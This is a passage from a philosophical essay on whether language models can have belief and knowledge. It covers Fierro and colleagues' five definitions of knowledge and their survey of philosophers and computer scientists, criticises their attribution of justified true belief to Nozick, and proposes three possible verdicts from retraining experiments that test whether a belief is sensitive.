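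These doubts don't rule out belief in the sense used here, but they suggest further checks. An experimenter can ask the same question in the voices of different speakers and compare the model's stated confidence with its probabilities. If the answer depends on who seems to be talking, the model lacks the stable disposition that belief requires.

### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They also asked 105 volunteers to rate a statement of each definition from 1 to 5. About half of the volunteers were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, and ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement.

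| Definition | What a model needs in order to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes it, everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes it with a justification that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
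| Knowledge as basic | The model has p in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | The model probably believes p and its relevant consequences, and these are probably true | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Because these answers conflict, Fierro and colleagues conclude that, under the true-belief definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under the justified definition, because it could produce a step-by-step explanation, and under the predictive definition, because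 "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in most cases.

Fierro and colleagues mistakenly attribute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Nozick and state that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition. Gettier's paper appeared in 1963, eighteen years before Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations*. Nozick's four conditions, as Barrington lists them, don't include justification. Topey explains that Nozick had no separate justification condition, but suggested that a belief is justified if it meets the sensitivity and adherence conditions.

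Because of this mistake, none of the five definitions requires sensitivity, the condition that retraining could test, so the survey can't show what the respondents think of it. The justified definition can also give a different verdict from a sensitivity test. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing for justification by tracing a belief to an explicit statement in the training text. A true belief about the dictator's birthplace would pass because it appears in his official biography, but the belief is still insensitive.

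The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More thought models could have knowledge in theory, including 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists. Respondents volunteered through mailing lists and the researchers' contacts, so these figures are only a rough guide to either profession.

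### Three verdicts

When a model gives a true answer about something that could have been otherwise, a retraining experiment with a proper control group could support one of three conclusions about that answer.

A model may have no belief about a fact if its answers to reworded and related questions don't fit together. For example, some of the models that Tian and Rizoiu corrected preferred the true capital but seemed unable to answer yes-or-no questions about it. If there is no belief, the sensitivity condition doesn't apply, although the model's direct answers may still carry information about the world, as a thermometer's readings do.

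The model may instead have a belief that isn't sensitive. An experimenter would have evidence of this if she thoroughly rewrote the corpus and the retrained model still output "Paris" and plans for walks along the Seine. But a belief can also be insensitive when the model's output follows its training text perfectly, as with the dictator's birthplace, and retraining can't reveal this insensitivity.

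Finally, the model's belief may be sensitive to the text without the experiment showing that it is sensitive to the fact. SDF comes closest to this result, although its models had first learned from ordinary text. Showing sensitivity to the fact also requires evidence that the writers would have reported the fact differently if it had been different. Such evidence is easy to find for the Eiffel Tower.

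Anyone who thinks the schoolgirl knows the capital of Australia would then have little reason to deny that the model knows where the tower is. The best remaining reason would be that knowledge also requires some care about sources, which the patient who trusted the discredited test didn't take.
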